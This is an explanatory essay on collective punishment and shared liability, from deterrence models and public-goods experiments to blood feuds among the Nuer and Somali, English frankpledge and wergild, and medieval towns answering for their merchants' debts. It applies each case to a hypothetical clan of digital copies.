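If the state cares only about deterrence and treats fines as costless, it should spend nothing on finding the offender. It can fine someone at random, as long as the fine is large enough. But few protesters could pay the $100,000 required. If the poorest can pay $2,000, the state must fine at least 50 people to reach the right level of deterrence. If the poorest can pay only $400, even fining all 200 is not enough. The state therefore has reason to punish larger groups when people are poor, as Hanson's ems would be.

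Prison costs money, so random punishment is no longer free. Suppose a day in prison costs the prisoner $500 and the state another $100. The police have narrowed the 200 protesters down to 50 suspects, with an even chance that the offender is among them. Jailing all 50 for a day costs $30,000, the same as jailing the 25 likeliest for two days. Because the police drop the least likely suspects first, halving the group reduces the chance of including the offender by less than half, while the sentence doubles, so deterrence rises. The state can then spend less on detection and keep deterrence at its original level. It should keep shrinking the group and lengthening the sentence until it has one suspect left or reaches the longest sentence it will accept.

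The same holds for fines once the state counts the harm of punishing innocent people. If a group of *n* contains the offender with probability *p*, the state punishes *n* − *p* innocent people on average. For example, if a group of ten has a 70 per cent chance of including the culprit, punishing it harms an average of 9.3 innocent people. The best policy is again either to punish a single suspect or to impose the largest acceptable penalty, so the state should punish a group only after raising the penalty to that maximum. Dillbary and Miceli stress that they aren't recommending group punishment. They worry that police and courts use it far too readily because they ignore the harm to innocent people, particularly those who belong to minorities.

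Dillbary and Miceli deliberately leave out of their models the chance that group members will police and inform on one another, which is the benefit Levinson had in mind. They also leave out the fact that punishing innocent people weakens the incentive to obey the law, because they think this matters little to most people. That is reasonable for 200 strangers, but less so for a small group. Suppose you belong to the group of ten and are sure that another member is about to commit the crime. You face a 40 per cent chance of losing $200 whether or not you commit one too. Unless a second crime makes the group easier to trace, yours costs you nothing extra and brings you $100. Copies who shared a weakness for the same temptation could often be in this position.

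### Experiments on group penalties

Most of the direct tests of group penalties come from the laboratory, because the closest field experiments concern group loans. The laboratory tests typically use a public good game, in which each player receives tokens and decides how many to put into a common project that pays out equally to everyone. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns the most by contributing nothing.

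Chapkovski and Han summarise earlier results that don't agree. In a game by Fatas and colleagues, whenever a group's average contribution fell below a threshold, one randomly chosen member got no share of the project. Players thought this unfair but contributed significantly more. However, the chance of exclusion rose with the number of people who contributed too little, so the rules themselves gave players a good reason to contribute. In an unpublished experiment by Dickson, one of five players could punish the other four collectively. The four contributed slightly more for a short time when the punisher gained from their contributions, and less when the punisher's interests conflicted with theirs. In a bribery game, threatening officials with collective sanctions didn't stop individuals from taking bribes.

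*Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* describes a game in which subgroups of three players could sanction other subgroups as a whole. Across 36 subgroups, those that contributed least received the most sanctions, but this didn't bring their contributions up to the level of the others.

Chapkovski and Han's experiment at Columbia University is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of penalty. Its 108 participants played 15 rounds in groups of three, and each player had 20 tokens per round. In each round, a computer had a one-in-three chance of checking a group's contributions. Under individual sanctions, any player who had put in ten tokens or fewer lost seven. Under collective sanctions, all three players lost seven tokens if any one of them had put in ten or fewer. In half of the sessions, players could also punish one another, paying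 one token for every two they took away.

When players couldn't punish one another, average contributions were almost the same under collective sanctions (8.06 tokens) and individual ones (8.20). When players could punish one another, they contributed less under collective sanctions (10.03 tokens) than under individual ones (11.35). The theory predicts the reverse, because players with more to lose should keep one another in line. A simple test comparing the averages found a significant difference, but the basic regressions did not, so the evidence that collective sanctions didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

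Most participants thought the collective rule unfair, and players who thought their rule fairer contributed more. Men contributed more under collective sanctions when players could punish one another (14.66 tokens against 10.00), while women contributed less (8.08 against 12.03). The experimenters hadn't planned to test for this difference, and only about 30 people played under each rule, so it may well be chance.

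The small size of the fine probably explains part of the result. A player who contributes 11 tokens gets 5.5 back, so contributing costs 5.5 tokens, while the expected fine for not contributing is 2.3. A selfish player would ignore the fine under either rule. The other two players already had a reason to punish him, since his failure to contribute cost them 5.5 tokens each. The collective fine added at most 2.3 tokens to that loss.

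The experiment also left out the group's advantage in knowledge. The computer's checks were free and accurate, so the other players had no information to add. Testing Levinson's argument would require a game in which players can see contributions that the authority can't, and can choose to report them, deal with the culprit themselves, or keep quiet.

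## How did kin groups answer for killings in societies without a state?

Families in a society without police have the inside knowledge that Chapkovski and Han's experiment left out. They know their own members well, and nobody else can investigate a killing. They may also lose lives or cattle if a member kills an outsider.

Suppose a herder kills a man from another family in a quarrel over a cow. No court will try him, so the dead man's brothers set out to kill him, and if they can't reach him they may kill his brother instead. The herder's relatives therefore have a reason to calm him down before the quarrel turns violent and, after the killing, to collect enough cattle to persuade the other family to accept payment. The hostility between the two families, which lasts until one side pays or the other takes revenge, is called a *blood feud*.

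The legal scholar Posner (1980), in *A Theory of Primitive Society, with Special Reference to Law*, argues that this arrangement may have been efficient where there was no government. A killer who might not fear one avenger will fear twenty. His relatives, who don't want to die for him, may hand him over or kill him themselves. They can also press him to accept arbitration by threatening to desert him if it comes to a fight. Levinson's case for group penalties relies on the same incentive, though in Posner's account the victim's family does the punishing.

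### Who paid, and how much?

In Posner's summary of many societies without a state, a killer's relatives had to pay the compensation if he couldn't or wouldn't. If nobody paid, the victim's family could take revenge on any of those relatives.

Among the Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, liability for a killing followed the male line. The anthropologist Evans-Pritchard reports in *The Nuer* (1940) that a dead man's kin tried to kill the slayer but had a right to kill any of his close relatives in that line. They could not kill the sons of the slayer's mother's brother, mother's sister or father's sister, because those cousins belonged to other lineages. A mediator known as the leopard-skin chief could arrange a payment in cattle but could not make anyone accept it.

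The killer's uncles on his father's side, and their sons, normally helped him pay. If he killed one of those cousins, the relatives who would have contributed were instead owed compensation, so the amount fell to about twenty cattle.

The Nuer took these boundaries seriously. When the colonial government seized hostages at a cattle camp to force people to hand over two prophets, the Nuer complained to Evans-Pritchard mainly that the hostages came from the wrong lineages. They objected more to the choice of group than to the idea of holding one man for another's conduct.

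Among the Somali, close kinsmen jointly paid and received compensation for killings as a *diya-paying group* (*diya* is blood money). In his preface to *Spared from the Spear* (1998), a Red Cross study of Somali customs of war, the anthropologist I. M. Lewis gives the formal price of a man's life as 100 camels and of a woman's as 50. For a man's death, a group of 300 men would owe one camel for every three members. British Somaliland had more than 360 such groups in 1958. Each contained smaller circles that also paid together, usually men with a common ancestor three or four generations back.

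Kinship alone did not make these men liable for one another. Lewis argues in *Clanship and Contract in Northern Somaliland* that explicit treaties were the foundation of every formal political unit among the northern herders. SIDRA Institute's *The Clannish Dogma of Hiil Iyo Hoo* (2024) notes that some groups include men from different lineages who have agreed to live together. Similarly, the common origin of Nora's copies might make an agreement easier to reach, but they would still need one, and they could admit a member who was not a copy.

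In Anglo-Saxon England, the payment for a killing was called the *wergild* ("man-price"), and it depended on the victim's rank. A Kentish law code, the *Dooms of Hlothaere and Eadric* (685-86), set it at 300 shillings for a nobleman and 100 for a freeman. An older Kentish list, which Fordham University reproduces in translation, also set payments for injuries. These included 50 shillings for a foot, half the payment for a freeman's life, and ten for a big toe.

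The code of 685–86 also gave masters a reason to give up a killer. If a servant killed a nobleman, his master had to hand him over and pay the price of three ordinary men. If the servant escaped, the master had to add the price of a fourth man and bring people to swear that the master had been unable to catch him.

### Disowning a killer

Under the *Dooms of Edmund (942-46)*, issued by King Edmund of England, a killer bore the feud alone unless he paid the full wergild within twelve months, with his friends' help. If his kinsmen abandoned him and refused to pay, they were free of the feud as long as they gave him neither food nor protection. A kinsman who sheltered him afterwards forfeited everything he owned to the king and became a target of the feud too. Anyone in the victim's family who took revenge on a person other than the killer also forfeited everything.

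Families had abandoned offenders before Edmund's time. The *Dooms of Edward the Elder (901-24)* mention convicted thieves who lost their freedom because their kindred had deserted them and nobody else would pay. Edmund added protection from revenge for a killer's relatives once they had cut him off.

Suppose twenty kinsmen would each have to give 10 shillings towards a wergild of 200. Before Edmund's law, each expected to lose 10 shillings, or possibly his life, if one of the others killed somebody. Afterwards he could avoid both by disowning the killer. The family therefore had less reason to restrain a violent member, but he had more reason to restrain himself, because he might have to face his enemies without money or a place to hide. The victim's family was more likely to go unpaid. The rule also needed a king who could confiscate the property of people who broke it, so the Nuer could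 not have used it.

A copy clan with the same right would disown East-2 as soon as the fraud came to light. The shipping firm would get $10,000 instead of $100,000, and the clan's guarantee would be worth very little to customers. A clan could avoid this by letting members disown a copy only for wrongs it commits after they give public notice. The notice would warn customers, and the copies would still have a reason to watch one another until they gave it. The clan would also need an equivalent of the ban on giving food and protection, such as a ban on lending the disowned copy money or computing time.

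### From revenge to payment

Posner argues that growing wealth moved societies from revenge to payment. Society loses less through payment, which only moves cattle from one family to another, than through revenge, which destroys a life. But a family can pay only if it owns more than it needs to survive. In some societies, a man who could not pay gave a child instead. Making relatives liable also helps, because custom can then set a price that few people could pay alone.

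He also explains that custom set a standard tariff, such as 40 cattle for a freeman and 20 for a slave, because two families with dozens of members each would find it hard to bargain over every death. The Somali and English tariffs fit this explanation well.

The evidence that kin restrained their own members is mixed. According to an ICRC study, Somali groups detained members who broke the rules, slaughtered their favourite animals, or handed a murderer to the victim's family for execution. But the study relies on traditional leaders' memories and on poetry, and Lewis warns that such sources idealise the past. Edmund's threat against anyone who fed a disowned killer suggests that relatives were often tempted to feed him.

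Posner's account, in which revenge comes first and payment replaces it as people grow richer, fits the Nuer less well, because they used both at the same time. Neighbours settled a killing quickly because they had to go on living together. Distant sections of a tribe often didn't pay compensation for killings, and different tribes neither offered nor expected it. Zdybel's *Coexistence of Retribution and Compensation in Early Law* describes a similar pattern across many societies, with revenge between distant groups, payment between nearer ones, and revenge again among very close kin. The Nuer don't obviously fit the last part of this pattern, since even the killing of a cousin normally ended in payment.

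Posner thinks liability works better when people belong to only one kin group. Where people count relatives through both parents, as in much of medieval Europe, a man may be related to both the killer and the victim, and it is unclear which side he should take. Tracing descent only through men avoids this problem. A copy clan would avoid it too, because every copy has a single original, although a copy could still owe loyalty to an employer or a spouse.

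### From the clan to the individual

*The Rise and Fall of Communal Liability in Ancient Law* (Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci, 2003) connects shared liability with shared property. Where a chief held the family's goods for everyone, a victim could claim only from the family as a whole. The same thinking could produce strange punishments, as in the Babylonian Code of Hammurabi, which required a builder's son to be put to death if a house the builder had built collapsed and killed the owner's son.

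Their model shows why the arrangement worked less well as clans grew. A clan of *N* members divides its wealth *W* equally, so each consumes *Y* = *W*/*N*. Its wealth is

*W* = *K* + *w*(*S*) − *C*

where *K* is what the clan starts with, *w*(*S*) is what a member's effort *S* at work and keeping watch adds, and *C* is the cost of the wrongs he does to outsiders, which the clan has to pay for. A member enjoys the whole benefit of his own wrongdoing but bears only 1/*N* of its cost. He goes on until the satisfaction from a little more wrongdoing equals 1/*N* of the satisfaction he would get from consuming the amount it costs the clan.

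Suppose a raid is worth 10 cattle to the raider and costs his clan 40 in compensation, shared equally. In a clan of two his share is 20, so he doesn't raid, but in a clan of eight it is only five, so he does. A larger clan also gives each man less reason to keep watch on the others, because preventing the raid saves him 20 cattle in the small clan and five in the large one. Wealth also weakens the deterrent, since losing five cattle matters less to a rich household while the raid remains just as tempting.

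Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci suggest that clans grew because large groups were better at defence and production, and that this growth pushed societies towards individual liability. They date the change in Hebrew law to the sixth century BCE, when the prophet Ezekiel taught that a son does not bear his father's guilt. Before that, strong chiefs and a lack of privacy had limited the problems of shared liability in large clans.

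The model leaves out punishment inside the clan. If the clan made the raider repay the 40 cattle, its size would no longer matter, at least while he had the cattle. Levine and Modica's work on peer discipline suggests that large groups can discipline their members when checking on them takes little effort. Copies might therefore be able to maintain a large clan, but if each earns only enough to keep running, none could repay much.

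Some of the historical evidence fits the model. The Nuer confined direct liability to small lineages, and the inner Somali circles went back three or four generations, about the same limit that Parisi and Dari-Mattiacci find in the Bible. But Lewis reports that diya-paying groups were larger and more stable among the farming herders of southern Somalia than among the nomads around them. In England, the king limited the liability of kin by threatening to confiscate property, so the growth of royal power seems at least as important as the growth of families. Somali clans still share liability decades after the state collapsed in the early 1990s, but Somalia is also poor, so we can't tell from this case whether poverty or the lack of a strong state keeps the practice alive.

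### What the system cost

Payment did not always end a feud. The Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that "a feud never ends". The dead man's kinsmen used some of the cattle they were paid to marry a wife to his ghost, and prayed that she would bear a son to avenge him. Men whose villages were at feud went to dances in war formation, because knocking into the wrong person could start a fight. Feuds may have ended more reliably in early medieval Europe. *Feud Law*, by the economist David Friedman, quotes a description in which a wronged family made a show of its anger to press the other side to pay, and a revenge killing that followed the correct procedure ended the dispute.

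The system also gave weak families little protection. A Nuer's chance of redress depended partly on the strength of his lineage, and Evans-Pritchard concluded that people very rarely got any without force or the threat of it. In England, a thief could lose his freedom if he had no relatives willing to pay for him. Tariffs based on rank or sex also made some people cheaper to kill. In a clan of copies, a copy with few siblings or a branch with no savings would be in a similarly weak position, because customers would have less reason to accept its guarantee.

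The legal historian Mark Weiner describes another drawback in *The Rule of the Clan* (2013). He argues that when everyone's honour and safety depend on everyone else's behaviour, relatives put strong pressure on one another to conform, and the law treats people as parts of a family, with no legal identity of their own. He also thinks the system can easily get out of control. His example is Gaza in 2006, where human rights observers counted 214 acts of revenge in clan feuds, with 90 deaths and 336 injuries. Some feuds began with trivial events, such as a car hitting a donkey cart. But Gaza had modern weapons and a weak government, so we can learn little from these figures about how deadly feuds were among people armed with spears.

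Weiner concludes that individual freedom needs a strong central state, because clans will return without one. The economist Arnold Kling, in *State, Clan, and Liberty*, finds Weiner's account of clan life convincing but thinks Weiner exaggerates by treating clan rule as the only alternative to such a state. In a debate in Cato Unbound (2014), Kling argued that the nuclear family makes a return to clans unlikely in English-speaking countries. Daniel McCarthy replied to Weiner that all politics is clannish, and John Fabian Witt doubted that states naturally favour freedom.

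English history somewhat supports Witt's doubt, because kings who limited the liability of kin still made people answer for one another. Edmund ordered every man to be responsible for those under his protection and on his land, and required people of bad repute to have someone stand surety for them. Later kings extended a similar duty to groups of neighbours.

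## How did frankpledge work, and did it keep order?

Frankpledge was a medieval English system that put most ordinary men into small groups, called tithings, whose members had to bring one another to court. If a man accused of a crime fled, the rest of his tithing owed the king a fine. A man's relatives had once answered for him, but the members of a tithing were only neighbours, required by law to join.

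Both parts of the system had Anglo-Saxon roots. Tenth-century kings required some men to have a surety and divided counties into districts called hundreds, and hundreds into tithings. Villagers also had to report one another. Under the *Dooms of Edgar (946-63)*, a man who bought livestock on a journey had to announce it when he came home. If he hadn't done so within five nights, his neighbours had to tell the official in charge of the hundred or be punished themselves. The word *frankpledge* first appears in a law book from the reign of Henry I, in the early twelfth century. Historians dispute how much of the system existed before the Norman Conquest of 1066, but every man's tithing became his surety only under the Norman kings and their successors.

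### Joining a tithing

Boys joined frankpledge at twelve. *A Study of Legal Process in Medieval England* (Keller, 1963) reports that Bracton, the great English law book of the thirteenth century, exempted magnates, knights and their relatives, clergy and freemen. In practice, many free villagers had to report to the authorities along with the unfree. Women stayed outside the system, but a husband had to produce his wife, just as a lord had to produce the men of his household.

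A tithing usually had ten or twelve men under a head, known as the tithingman or chief pledge, and clerks often named the group after him. In parts of the south-west a whole village formed a single tithing. Members swore to keep the peace. Summerson (1996) explains in *Maitland and the Criminal Law in the Age of Bracton* that an outsider who settled in a village had to join a tithing, and the village paid a penalty if he didn't. But the system never covered the whole country. Cheshire and the far northern counties had no frankpledge, and in 1248 royal judges learned that the Gloucestershire hundred of Berkeley had no tithings.

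Officials checked membership at the *view of frankpledge*, a court that normally met twice a year. The sheriff held it, or a local lord who had acquired the right. Whoever held it made sure that every male who should belong to a tithing did, and the heads of the tithings reported offences. In a writ of 1218, printed in Morris's *The Frankpledge System* (1910), the king ordered the knights, free tenants and others of a Berkshire hundred to attend the sheriff's court. By 1325 a statute listed what the sheriff should ask about, including clothes thieves, rapes, forged money and criminals whom nobody had chased.

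The legal historian F. W. Maitland thought lords valued the view of frankpledge mainly for the power it gave them, since it made villagers "tell tales of one another".

### From accusation to fine

Every few years, royal judges visited each county on a tour called an eyre. If an accused man did not appear, they asked which tithing he belonged to and put it "in mercy", meaning it owed the king a fine. The sheriff seized the fugitive's goods. The county court then summoned him at four sessions and outlawed him at the next if he still hadn't come. From then on, anyone could arrest him, or kill him if he resisted.

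The translated court rolls in *Judicial Records (1220-83)* include a case from Spernal in Warwickshire. Agnes, the widow of Robert Wood, accused Thomas, son of Hubert, of killing her husband, and she accused five other men of helping.

1. Agnes pursued the five helpers at several sessions of the county court. None of them appeared, and the county neither arrested nor outlawed them. Thomas, meanwhile, went on farming his land.
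2. The royal judges arrived in 1221, and Thomas came before them. Agnes had remarried, and because her new husband made no accusation, hers did not count. The judges therefore questioned the local jury. Thomas refused to accept a jury's verdict, but twelve jurors and twenty-four knights all declared him guilty, and he was hanged. The sheriff had to account for his goods, worth 34 shillings and sixpence.
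3. The villagers of Spernal did not appear when the judges called them, so the judges put the village in mercy.
4. The villagers then came and admitted that the five had gone on living there after the killing and that nobody had arrested them. The judges put the village in mercy a second time.
5. By this time the five had fled. All of them belonged to the frankpledge of Spernal, so the judges put the village in mercy a third time.

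Michael, one of the five, was the village reeve, who managed the estate for its lord. This may help explain why nobody arrested them. The judges also criticised the sheriff and the county, so the tithing was only one of several bodies that had failed.

No court had convicted any of the five helpers. Spernal owed its third fine because they were absent, and would have owed it even if all five had been innocent.

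### Producing a suspect and paying for a crime

A tithing had to produce a member accused of a crime for trial. It didn't have to compensate the victim's family, and no other member was hanged in his place. If he came to court, the tithing had done its duty, however serious his crime. When judges convicted a man, their clerks did not record which tithing he came from.

A group that must produce a suspect has different incentives from one that must pay for the harm he did. Suppose one man in a tithing of ten does 2,400 pence worth of harm, and the fine for failing to produce him is 80 pence. The other nine would each owe about 9 pence, perhaps a week's wages for a labourer, unless they handed him over. If they had to pay for the harm instead, each would owe about 267 pence whether or not he came to court. They would have much more reason to stop him beforehand, but handing him over afterwards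 would save them nothing. If nobody outside the tithing knew who had done it, they could avoid paying by keeping quiet.

In Nora's clan, a duty to produce the culprit would let East-1 report East-2 without losing any money. The shipping firm would learn the truth sooner but would still recover only $10,000.

The threat of a small fine also gave people little reason to tackle an armed man. One night bandits attacked a house in the Westbury hundred of Gloucestershire, then killed one neighbour who came to help and wounded another. Tithings did sometimes make arrests. In 1321 tithingmen and a constable in Northamptonshire caught Hugh Lucas in a field with another man's horse.

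A tithing could also avoid the fine by getting rid of a risky member. In 1255 William of Churchill sued two men for locking him up. They admitted it, but explained that his own tithing had reported him as a thief and refused to answer for him. A suspect with no one to answer for him could be banished. In 1221 a robbery suspect named John Alfolc refused a jury trial at Worcester. He had no tithing, and no lord would stand surety for him, so the judges took his goods and ordered him to leave the kingdom.

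### Fines on villages and hundreds

Several other rules made neighbours pay, and people who escaped one could fall under another.

| Rule | Who paid | What set it off | How to avoid paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankpledge | The tithing | An accused member fled | Produce him |
| Hue and cry | The village | Nobody chased a criminal after an alarm | Join the chase |
| Murdrum | The hundred | Someone killed a presumed Norman | Produce the killer, or prove that the victim was English |
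| Statute of Winchester | The hundred | A robbery | Catch the robbers within forty days |

The *hue and cry* was an alarm, raised by shouting and blowing horns, that everyone nearby had to answer. It also covered offenders who belonged to no tithing. In a case translated in the On-line Reference Book for Medieval Studies, one cleric killed another in the Oxford suburb of North Osney and fled. Clergy had no tithing, so the judges fined the suburb for failing to chase him. He later returned to Oxford and died in prison, but the suburb still owed the fine.

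Villages might also have to guard a suspect. In 1221 William de Bracy, suspected of a killing, took refuge in a Worcestershire church, and a royal officer ordered three villages to watch it. De Bracy walked out dressed as a monk, and all three villages had to pay.

The *murdrum* fine protected the Normans from the people they had conquered. If someone killed a Norman and the hundred didn't produce the killer, the hundred paid. Officials presumed that a victim was Norman unless his relatives proved otherwise, a procedure called presenting his Englishry. In 1266 Henry Colburn of Barford in Bedfordshire went out for a beer, and his mother found him dead the next morning with more than ten wounds. His brother and uncle proved that he was English, which protected the whole hundred from the fine but had nothing to do with who killed him. The distinction lost its purpose as Normans and English intermarried,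 yet the fine survived until 1340.

The hundred's liability for robberies had a clearer aim, which was to make local people give up the offenders they knew. In the opening of *The Statute of Winchester* (1285), Edward I complained that jurors would rather let crimes against strangers go unpunished than indict the offenders, many of whom were local men. He added that there had been no penalty for hiding them. Levinson's argument for collective sanctions also relies on what neighbours know.

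Under the statute, the hundred had to answer for a robbery victim's losses unless it caught the robbers within forty days. In 1328 two London merchants claimed £130 after a robbery. They had raised the hue and cry from town to town, but the towns had done nothing. The judges suspended the order to pay when another county reported that its men had arrested the robbers within the forty days.

This rule gave neighbours less reason to hide the culprit than a simple duty to pay would have. They still had a large sum at stake, but they could save all of it by catching him. But £130 spread over, say, 500 households comes to only about 62 pence each, so any one household might leave the chase to the others. An early printed treatise, whose contents Distant Reader lists, has a section on how inhabitants whom a court had forced to pay could recover shares from the rest of the hundred. A copy who paid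 a whole clan's debt would need a similar right.

### Did it keep order?

Summerson's figures for Gloucestershire are the best guide to how frankpledge worked in one county. The eyre of 1221 covered almost eighteen years, during which about 363 people died by violence. Only 27 of the killers had been hanged. Another 162 suspects, six for each killer hanged, had got away. They were outlaws, faced outlawry, or had confessed in a church and sworn to leave the country.

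Clerks recorded that 56 of the 162 had been in tithings and 25 in lords' households. Another 38 were outside the system, and the rolls don't show where the remaining 43 or so belonged. If every tithing that lost a man paid a fine, the whole county had about three such fines a year. We can't tell from these figures how often tithings succeeded, because clerks noted membership only for men who had escaped. The 56 might be nearly all the accused tithing members or a small minority of them.

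Frankpledge could do nothing about criminals nobody could identify. Unknown people committed 184 of the killings, about half the total, and many of these killers were probably bandits from outside the village.

Tithings were better organised by the county's next recorded eyre, in 1248. Some had still been whole villages in 1221, but every tithing on record in 1248 was a smaller group under a named head. Summerson thinks that villages had grown too large for all their men to keep an eye on one another. The killer was now unknown in only 38 of 148 deaths, about a quarter, so the courts had a named suspect for about 16 killings a year, up from about 10. The night watches that the king regulated in 1233 may have contributed as much to this improvement as the tithings did, and the earlier period also included a civil war. The rate of killing stayed the same, at about twenty a year.

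The Berkeley hundred, which had no tithings, had the highest homicide rate in the county in 1248, nearly twice that of the next hundred. Summerson takes this as a sign that tithings helped. But this is only one hundred, and officials may have failed to organise tithings there because it was already violent.

Maitland judged the criminal law of the period "exceedingly inefficient" because so few criminals were hanged. Summerson thinks he used the wrong measure. Arrests were difficult in a country of scattered villages and woods, so the authorities tried to make a suspect's name known and keep him out of the community. By that standard, outlawing a killer was a partial success, though Summerson accepts that law enforcement in Gloucestershire before 1221 was poor. The choice of standard also matters for a copy clan, because naming and excluding East-2 would protect future customers but would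 not repay the shipping firm.

The Gloucestershire rolls also show villages protecting their own people. Jurors accused two brothers, Roger and Ranulf, of killing a man and running away. Roger's village, Meon, kept silent about him. Another village, Admington, did the same and also falsely reported that the victim's widow, who had accused the brothers, was dead. The judges fined both villages, although they found that Roger had only been present at the killing. The villagers may well have lied to protect a man they knew to be innocent, and so withheld information the court would have wanted.

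### Fines as income, and the end of the system

The king gained from each failure, so his judges had a reason to look for them. A statute of 1267, reproduced in the D.C. Council's *52 Hen 3 ch23*, stopped the judges from fining villages just because some males of twelve or over had missed an inquest into a robbery or fire, as long as enough had come. Everyone still had to attend inquests into deaths. Lesser officials also made money. In 1255 a jury accused the bailiffs of Faversham in Kent of taking money from villages that had missed inquests, and the undersheriff of Gloucestershire was said to hold his court four times a year instead of two. These complaints, some probably exaggerated, suggest that neighbours paid a good deal for their failures, but not that fines on tithings were an important part of royal income. Maitland thought that regular fines were the only way to remind unpaid villagers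 of their police duties.

Frankpledge faded as the courts found other ways to make people appear. Keller argues that judges came to rely more on seizing a defendant's property and on bail, in which particular people promised to produce him. The Crown also held few eyres after 1294, so judges had fewer occasions to fine tithings. Justices of the peace and constables took over much of the work. The tithings lasted longer, and Merton Historical Society's *Medieval Morden* lists the chief pledges and tithing members of one Surrey manor between 1467 and 1481. In some places the head of the tithing eventually became the parish constable.

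The hundred's liability for robbery lasted longer than the duty to produce a neighbour. Edward III confirmed it in 1354, and English colonists took the statute to America. In 1912 *Alexander's British Statutes in Force in Maryland* still included the statute's chapter on chasing robbers from town to town.

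## How did medieval towns answer for their merchants' debts?

A medieval merchant could lose his goods because someone else from his town had not repaid a debt. Suppose a merchant from Siena borrowed money in Florence and went home without repaying it. The lender first had to ask the court in Siena for justice. If it gave him none, Florence could seize the goods of any Sienese merchant it could find, even one who had never met the debtor.

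Medieval towns answered for their merchants' debts under what the economic historian Avner Greif calls the *community responsibility system*. He argues in *The Birth of Impersonal Exchange* (2006) that it let merchants lend to strangers when no court had power over most of Europe and town courts favoured their own people. An early example is the charter that Henry I gave London in the early 1130s. Anyone who owed money to a Londoner had to pay it or come to London and prove that he owed nothing. If he did neither, the lender could take goods from the town, village or county where the debtor lived.

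### When would a town punish its own merchant?

Greif's fullest account, *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, models the system as a repeated game between lenders from one town and borrowers from another. The numbers below are invented, but the steps of the argument are Greif's.

A merchant from Barton asks to borrow 100 shillings from a lender in Lowick and offers to repay 110. If he repays the loan, he makes a profit of 15 shillings. If he runs off with the money, he gains 100. He doesn't expect to meet this lender again, and future lenders won't hear what he did. He would therefore do better to cheat, and the lender, who can see this, refuses the loan.

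The two towns' courts can solve the problem in four steps:

1. The lender complains to Lowick's court, which costs him 4 shillings.
2. The court spends 3 shillings checking his story. If it is true, the court seizes the goods of all Barton merchants in Lowick and demands 117 shillings from Barton, which covers the debt and both costs.
3. Barton's court spends another 3 shillings checking. If it agrees, it fines the cheat 120 shillings and sends 117 of them to Lowick.
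4. Lowick gives the lender 114 shillings and returns the goods.

The cheat loses 20 shillings overall, when he could have made 15 by paying. The lender recovers everything he spent, so he has reason to complain. A false complaint would cost him 4 shillings and gain him nothing.

But Barton's court has to be willing to fine its own merchant, and its judges care only about Barton. From their point of view, justice for the lender costs the town 120 shillings, because 117 go to Lowick and 3 go on the investigation. Refusing costs the town its trade with Lowick and the seized goods. Barton pays if

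*V* + *S* ≥ *D* + *C*

where *V* is the value of its living merchants' future profits in Lowick, *S* the value of the seized goods, *D* the debt with interest, and *C* the cost of the complaint and the two investigations. Suppose each Barton merchant earns 15 shillings a year in Lowick and will trade for another three years on average. Each also has goods there, which will be worth 20 shillings by the time he gets them back.

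| Barton merchants trading in Lowick | Future profits | Seized goods | Loss if Barton refuses | Cost of paying | Barton's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 20 | 65 | 120 | Protect the cheat |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 130 | 120 | Pay |
| 20 | 900 | 400 | 1,300 | 120 | Pay |

The system can work even if the court is unfair, because judges who care nothing for the lender will still give him his money back when twenty merchants' trade is at stake. It can also deter a merchant from defaulting in his last year of trading, when he has no future profits to lose, because the court acts for younger merchants who want to go on trading.

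Lowick must also prefer to return the goods. Keeping everything it seized from the twenty merchants would gain it 400 shillings. Suppose its lenders earn 10 shillings on each loan to a Barton merchant but only 2 by investing at home. Twenty loans a year for three years then earn 480 shillings more than investing at home, so Lowick returns the goods. If lenders could earn 5 shillings at home, the loans would earn only 300 more, and Lowick would do better to keep the goods.

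In the table, the seized goods change the outcome for a town with two merchants but not for a town with twenty. Greif therefore expected towns to give up seizures as trade grew, and he found some evidence that they did. Twelfth-century Florentine treaties threatened seizure, but by the early fourteenth century merchants normally had a month to leave with their goods after Florence authorized their seizure.

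### Why did trade still stop from time to time?

So far we have assumed that the two courts always agree about the facts, but two honest courts could hear the same evidence and reach different conclusions. They often had to judge old debts or vague contracts, and sometimes one of the parties had died or an agent claimed to have paid on his master's behalf.

In 1238 a woman named Beatrice asked the Florentine court to act against Pisa because the heirs of a Pisan viscount owed her money. Pisa denied the debt, but Florence granted her request. A 1214 treaty between the two towns already provided for retaliation whenever the judges could not settle a dispute.

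Retaliation hurt honest traders, but the system depended on it. Lowick could invent debts if Barton paid every claim, and Barton would never pay if Lowick dropped every claim that Barton denied. Denying a genuine debt saves Barton 120 shillings, while a stoppage costs its twenty merchants 300 shillings a year. Leaving aside any seized goods, the stoppage has to last about five months before the lie costs more than it saves. A much longer stoppage would waste trade without deterring Barton much more.

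This fits the way towns suspended retaliation after a time and resumed trade, even if nobody had paid the debt in full. A Florentine statute of 1325 allowed retaliation over lost money and goods, unjust taxes and detention, but not as revenge for physical injuries.

The penalties could fall on people who had nothing to do with trade. Students asked for protection from seizure in Bologna in 1155 and in Florence in 1171.

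### What did a lender need to know?

A lender needed to know a stranger's real name and town, so that the town could fine the right man, but not whether the stranger had paid his past debts. Greif (1997), in *On the Social Foundations and Historical Development of Institutions*, stresses that the system could work only where people generally knew who belonged to which community. The eleventh-century Maghribi traders, by contrast, relied on their reputation among themselves, not on shared liability.

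Membership was hard to prove when most ordinary people had no surname and there were no photographs, so towns vouched for their members' identity. Merchants from one town travelled together, often stayed in their own lodgings, and witnessed one another's contracts. Their dialect also helped identify them. At the great fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, some communities had their own scribes, so a contract in the scribe's hand showed which community the borrower came from.

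A lender might easily establish that a borrower was one of Nora's copies, since they all share her memories, but it would be harder to tell which one. If East-1 and East-2 could each pass for the other, the clan might not know whom to fine. Each copy would need a way to sign that the others could not imitate, such as a secret key it created after the copying.

### How widespread was the system?

Greif's evidence comes mainly from England and Florence. By 1256, 65 per cent of England's urban population lived in towns whose charters regulated this kind of seizure, counting only towns with at least 5,000 people in 1300. In Florence, 33 of the 44 surviving commercial treaties made before 1300 contain the system's rules, and the treaties mention at least 23 other Italian towns.

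Records of disputes are better evidence of what towns actually did than charters and treaties, which show what towns were supposed to do. Greif counts 36 cases of dispute, confiscation or trade stoppage between Florence and as many as 25 other cities from 1280 to 1298. The letters of the mayor of London from 1324 to 1333 include 139 on economic matters, and 59 of those mention community responsibility. Only about a quarter of the 59 concern commercial deals, and most of the others concern stolen goods or disputed tolls. The letters show that towns expected one another to answer for their members, but they are weaker evidence that this made lending possible.

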